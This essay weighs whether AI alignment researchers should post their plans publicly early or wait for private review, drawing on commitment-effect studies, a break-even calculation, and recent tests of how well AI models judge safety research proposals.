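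Karnofsky began an investigation of human history by writing that life had gradually and consistently got better. He soon reversed this and wrote that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right that we still haven't matched. He now thinks both answers were wrong. But he also thinks that if he had tried to read everything before forming a view, he would have been reading forever. Once he had written down a claim, he could tell which reading mattered.

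This is a better argument for writing early than for posting early. Karnofsky asks for feedback only when he can no longer easily find flaws in his own case, first from people he knows and then from experts and the public. According to *First Post* (2021), which introduces his blog, he writes most posts at least a month before publishing them. If he had published his first draft about history, he would have publicly made a claim that he later reversed in the same investigation.

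### The case for waiting

In *Cached Selves*, Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) warn that almost anything a person says without obvious outside pressure can "hijack your self-concept". As in self-perception theory, a remark made to please someone can turn into a conviction. They worry in particular that people who work for a cause, and talk to possible donors and recruits all week, may come to believe whatever those allies want to hear. An alignment author who posts for colleagues and funders is in a similar position.

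The essay's evidence is weaker now than it looked in 2009. The essay uses the yard sign study's 76% as a guide to how strong commitment effects can be, but later foot-in-the-door studies usually found much weaker ones. A smaller problem is that one of the two authors, in a note added in 2021, doubts that most priming studies would replicate, but says they haven't looked into it in depth. (Priming is the supposed influence of a passing cue, such as a word, on later judgments.) This doubt mostly doesn't affect the argument, because the essay mentions priming mainly as a related effect and relies on commitment experiments such as Festinger and Carlsmith's and the yard sign study.

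Salamon and Rayhawk also describe an experiment in which Jonathan Freedman warned boys aged seven to nine not to play with a battery-operated robot. When another researcher later said they could, most of the boys who had been severely threatened played with it, while most of those who had been only mildly threatened and left unsupervised did not. Like the yard sign study, this experiment measured what people did, so it is weak evidence about how they weigh objections.

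A commenter on the essay suggested a "thought quarantine", in which you test a new idea for a while before adopting it, however convincing it seems, because you might otherwise become attached to it before you notice its flaws. An author can post her plan during the quarantine if she presents it as one she hasn't accepted yet, but she breaks the quarantine if she decides the plan is right, even if she only does so in her notebook.

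MIRI had different reasons for waiting. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as aiming an AI system at a goal, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from "lots of half-confused thoughts". He compared this work to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with discoveries about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in three lines of mathematics, and most scientists could wait for his version. Soares also thought MIRI would make faster progress if its researchers felt less pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

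He also worried that a deeper understanding of alignment might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Because nobody can easily predict where an insight will lead, researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

These reports describe how the work felt and don't show whether the ideas were better. In the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who expected to explain themselves to a stranger thought in more complex ways, as long as they hadn't yet taken a position. An audience might leave a researcher with fewer ideas but make her examine them more carefully. The private retreats had an audience too. MIRI's researchers stated their views in front of colleagues they would go on working with, who may have shared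 more of their assumptions than a stranger on a forum would.

Soares said he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should convince everyone, and he didn't argue that publishing makes people stubborn. A researcher who isn't worried about helping AI companies, and whose plan is already clear enough to explain, could accept most of what he wrote and still publish her plan.

Some authors regret posting early because of how readers reacted. One little-known author in AI safety argued by unusual steps for an unpopular conclusion and got dismissive comments. He later wished he had waited until he could explain the idea better, and he now has more of his discussions in calls with established researchers. Public criticism also commits the critics, so a reader who has called a rough first version hopeless under his own name may be slower to admit that a later version is good.

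### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can agree that criticism is useful and that people get attached to what they have said, yet disagree about how often comments find a decisive flaw. Nobody seems to have counted. Richard Ngo's objection to Alex Turner's theorems is a memorable success for public criticism, but readers who doubted John Wentworth's plan offered no test that could settle the matter. To estimate how often comments succeed, someone would have to sample old agenda posts, ask independent experts which contained a decisive flaw, and check whether the comments had found it.

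Authors also have to act on a good comment, not just admit that it is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, and concluded that the models did worse than human researchers. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a reader asked whether the humans had been allowed to discuss their judgments when the models hadn't. The team confirmed this and offered a narrower conclusion, that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". The reader urged them to edit the post, because people would otherwise repeat the broader claim, but the post's summary has kept its original wording.

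The team had a reason for leaving the qualification out, since each discussion involved only two people working for less than an hour. Still, anyone counting replies would record the criticism as successful, even though people who read only the top of the post would never learn of it. Any estimate of how often authors act on comments therefore depends on whether we count concessions in replies or only changes to the top of the post.

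Private reviewers may do as well as public ones, and the same project offers some evidence about them. Researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After a discussion, the judgments they were strongly confident in matched those of people who hadn't been part of it 68% of the time. Some of the original disagreements came from misreadings, which a conversation can clear up quickly. But part of the increase came from leaving out the less confident judgments, which stayed near chance even after discussion.

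An author learns very little from one expert's overall opinion of her plan, whether it arrives in an email or a public comment. She can learn much more from a specific objection because she can check it herself. Private reviewers are easier to question at length, but she chooses them and may choose people who think as she does.

The two sides also disagree about whether making a view public adds to the commitment that writing it down already creates. Signing an answer made no clear difference in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, but writing for publication made people harder to persuade in the study by Hovland, Campbell and Brock. If the commitment comes mostly from writing, waiting could be the worst choice for some researchers, because they would become attached to their plans over months of private drafting without getting comments that might have corrected them.

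### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 authors each have a plan with one serious flaw. If they post their plans, commenters find the flaw 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a few private reviewers. Authors who hear about the flaw in private fix or drop the plan 80% of the time.

Private review therefore corrects

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

or 24 of the 100 plans. If *a* is the share of authors who act on public criticism, posting corrects more plans when

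0.60 × *a* > 0.24, which means *a* > 0.40

Public posting is therefore better unless publicity makes authors less than half as likely to act. None of the experiments suggests that the audience alone has so large an effect, although none of them measured it in authors. People who wrote down an estimate of the number of peas in a bowl were about half as likely to end up near the helpful figure as people who wrote nothing. But that difference includes the effect of writing something down, which an author who sends a draft to private reviewers has also done.

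Authors might also act on fewer public comments for reasons unrelated to commitment. A stranger's comment may be harder to understand, or may arrive among 30 others that are wrong.

The result depends on how good the private reviewers are. If they find the flaw 45% of the time, posting is better only if authors act on more than 60% of public criticism. If they find it only 15% of the time, acting on 20% is enough. An author who can ask a few experts for review therefore has a better reason to wait than a newcomer who knows nobody in the field.

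Mistaken criticism matters as well. Add 100 authors whose plans are sound, and suppose that commenters raise a persuasive but wrong objection to 40 of them, while private reviewers do so to ten. If a fifth of these authors give up, posting loses eight good plans and private review loses two. Treating a lost good plan as equal to an uncorrected bad one, posting now needs

60 × *a* − 8 > 24 − 2

so *a* has to be above 50%.

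An author can also use both kinds of review, by showing the plan to private reviewers, fixing what they find and then posting it. In the pessimistic case, commenters would have found every flaw that the private reviewers found. Private review still corrects 24 of the 100 flawed plans. Commenters then find 30 flaws that the private reviewers missed, and if authors act on 40% of those, they correct another 12. The total is 36, compared with 24 for either method alone.

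On these numbers, the order matters less than doing both, and the main question is how long the private stage should last. A few weeks might do little harm. After a year, other people could have spent months on the same flawed idea, and the author would have far more work to discard if a commenter found the flaw.

The calculation also leaves out how readers respond to criticism. Even if an author ignores a public criticism, other researchers can read it and decide not to build on her plan, whereas a private criticism reaches only her. Someone who cares more about the field's beliefs than the author's should therefore favor posting even when *a* is somewhat below the threshold.

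### Whether AI reviewers could replace public critics

An AI reviewer could criticize an author's work privately, at any hour and as early as the first paragraph. If it were good enough, she could get most of what a public post offers before anyone else had seen her take a position. In the example, AI help that increased private detection from 30% to 45% would raise the threshold for posting from 40% to 60%.

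To build their test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for empirical safety research, many in response to questions reconstructed from human proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The final test kept 92 pairs with clearly different scores, based on judgments the researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. A model taking the test had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

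The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and most of the other models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The top score also tends to include some luck when many models take a small test.

Models that are stronger in general don't seem to have gained this ability. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. In a broader comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models all fell short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

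The comparison with humans isn't entirely fair to the models, because the humans had a discussion. Commenters on *TASTE* also argued that both sides had too little time. The humans had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 had no web search. The model's 60% isn't directly comparable to the 53% that researchers reached before any discussion, because the 92 pairs exclude close calls, which makes them easier. The figures therefore don't show that the model beats a lone human.

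Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but in them both proposals try to solve the same problem, and an author choosing between rival plans would need help with that kind of comparison. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how closely each proposal answered the question.

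*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found more mixed results. The best AI judge ranked pairs of scientific proposals in the same order as a human panel 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for individual human reviewers. But it picked the panel's favorite only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for humans, and the panel's least favorite 60% of the time, compared with 75%. The models came closest to human judgment on clarity and detail, and differed more on novelty and feasibility. AI feedback may therefore be more useful to an author for judging how well she explained her plan than for judging whether it could work.

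In both of these proposal tests, the model gives a choice or a score, whereas the commenter in the opening example found a false assumption. A model could be poor at predicting experts' tastes and still be good at finding a faulty step in an argument. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that skill in *SoundnessBench*. They reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions and tested whether models could judge if the methods were sound, using the original reviewers' ratings as the answer. Current models were persistently too optimistic. A reviewer with that fault would tend to approve a flawed plan, and an author who already believed in her plan would have little reason to question the approval.

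She can reduce this problem by asking for the three most damaging objections and checking each one, instead of asking whether the plan is good. She could also have one model attack the plan and another defend it, without revealing which side she is on. But she can ignore any answer she dislikes without anyone knowing, whereas a public critic can ask a week later why she hasn't replied.

For now, AI reviewers look more useful as an addition to private review than as a replacement for public critics. None of these tests measured whether authors act on a model's feedback. Because a private warning from a model carries no risk of embarrassment, authors might find it easy to accept or easy to dismiss.

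### Choices between posting and waiting

An author can write drafts she expects to erase, since the students who used the erasable pad stuck to their answers less firmly than those who used paper. Karnofsky's method is somewhat similar, since he keeps replacing his answer. But an author who erases a draft will still remember the arguments she came up with while writing it, and in the debating tournaments, 15 minutes of preparing one side was enough to shift people's beliefs. Writing a case for the other side, as Karnofsky also does, seems a better way to counter the effect of those arguments.

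Judging by the accountability research, small private circulation is safer when the readers are well informed and the author doesn't know their views, which often rules out close colleagues. Close colleagues' agreement may also have the most effect on what the author comes to believe, if the experiments on tailoring a description to a trusted listener apply here. At least one reviewer should be someone whose opinion the author can't guess. Like the committee members, the reviewers could list their objections separately before discussing them.

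Salamon and Rayhawk list anonymity among the possible ways to reduce consistency pressure. A pseudonym protects an author's name, but once it has a year of posts and a high karma score, she has its reputation to protect too. Using a new pseudonym for each idea would avoid this, but she would lose the readers who would have taken her seriously. Neither approach would do much to reduce self-persuasion, so pseudonyms look most useful to someone who fears what an employer or funder would think.

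They also suggest leaving "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to withdraw. But if the researcher makes a vague claim, such as that her approach "may offer some insight into parts of the problem", critics can't show that she is wrong. She would do better to make a definite claim with a probability, such as "I think this assumption holds, with 70% confidence", which is easy to criticize and fairly easy to revise.

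Posting a question is another way to get criticism before taking a position. She might describe the assumption and ask whether anyone knows of a case where it fails, without mentioning the seven posts that would depend on it. If someone does, she has lost only an afternoon's work. People may put less effort into answering a question than into refuting a bold thesis, so this works best when the question is narrow enough for an expert to answer in a paragraph.

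She could also post rival hypotheses. Suppose she thinks that exactly one of three plans will work, and gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. A commenter raises an objection to the leading plan that is three times as likely to come up if the plan is flawed as if it works. That plan's probability should fall to 25%, and the other two should rise to 45% and 30%. If she had published only the first plan, she would have to report a failure, but with all three on record she can report that another plan has taken the lead, which should be easier to write and is just as accurate. Posting all three keeps her from having a single conclusion to defend, though the experiments didn't test this approach directly.

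Of these choices, naming in advance what would change her mind has the most direct experimental support, from Ebersole's studies of people who committed to a test. Salamon and Rayhawk suggest telling people in advance that you often change your mind. That may remove some embarrassment, but an author can say it in every post without ever changing her mind. A specific condition is harder to evade. Before publishing, she could tell her private reviewers which assumption the plan depends on and what kind of counterexample would make her drop it, then ask them to look for one.

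For the same reason, she could order the series differently. Authors usually begin with background and definitions and reach the risky claim several posts later, when an audience is already waiting. If she had started by posting only the assumption that everything else depends on, with the condition that would make her abandon it, the commenter could have found the flaw before she had two more posts to defend.
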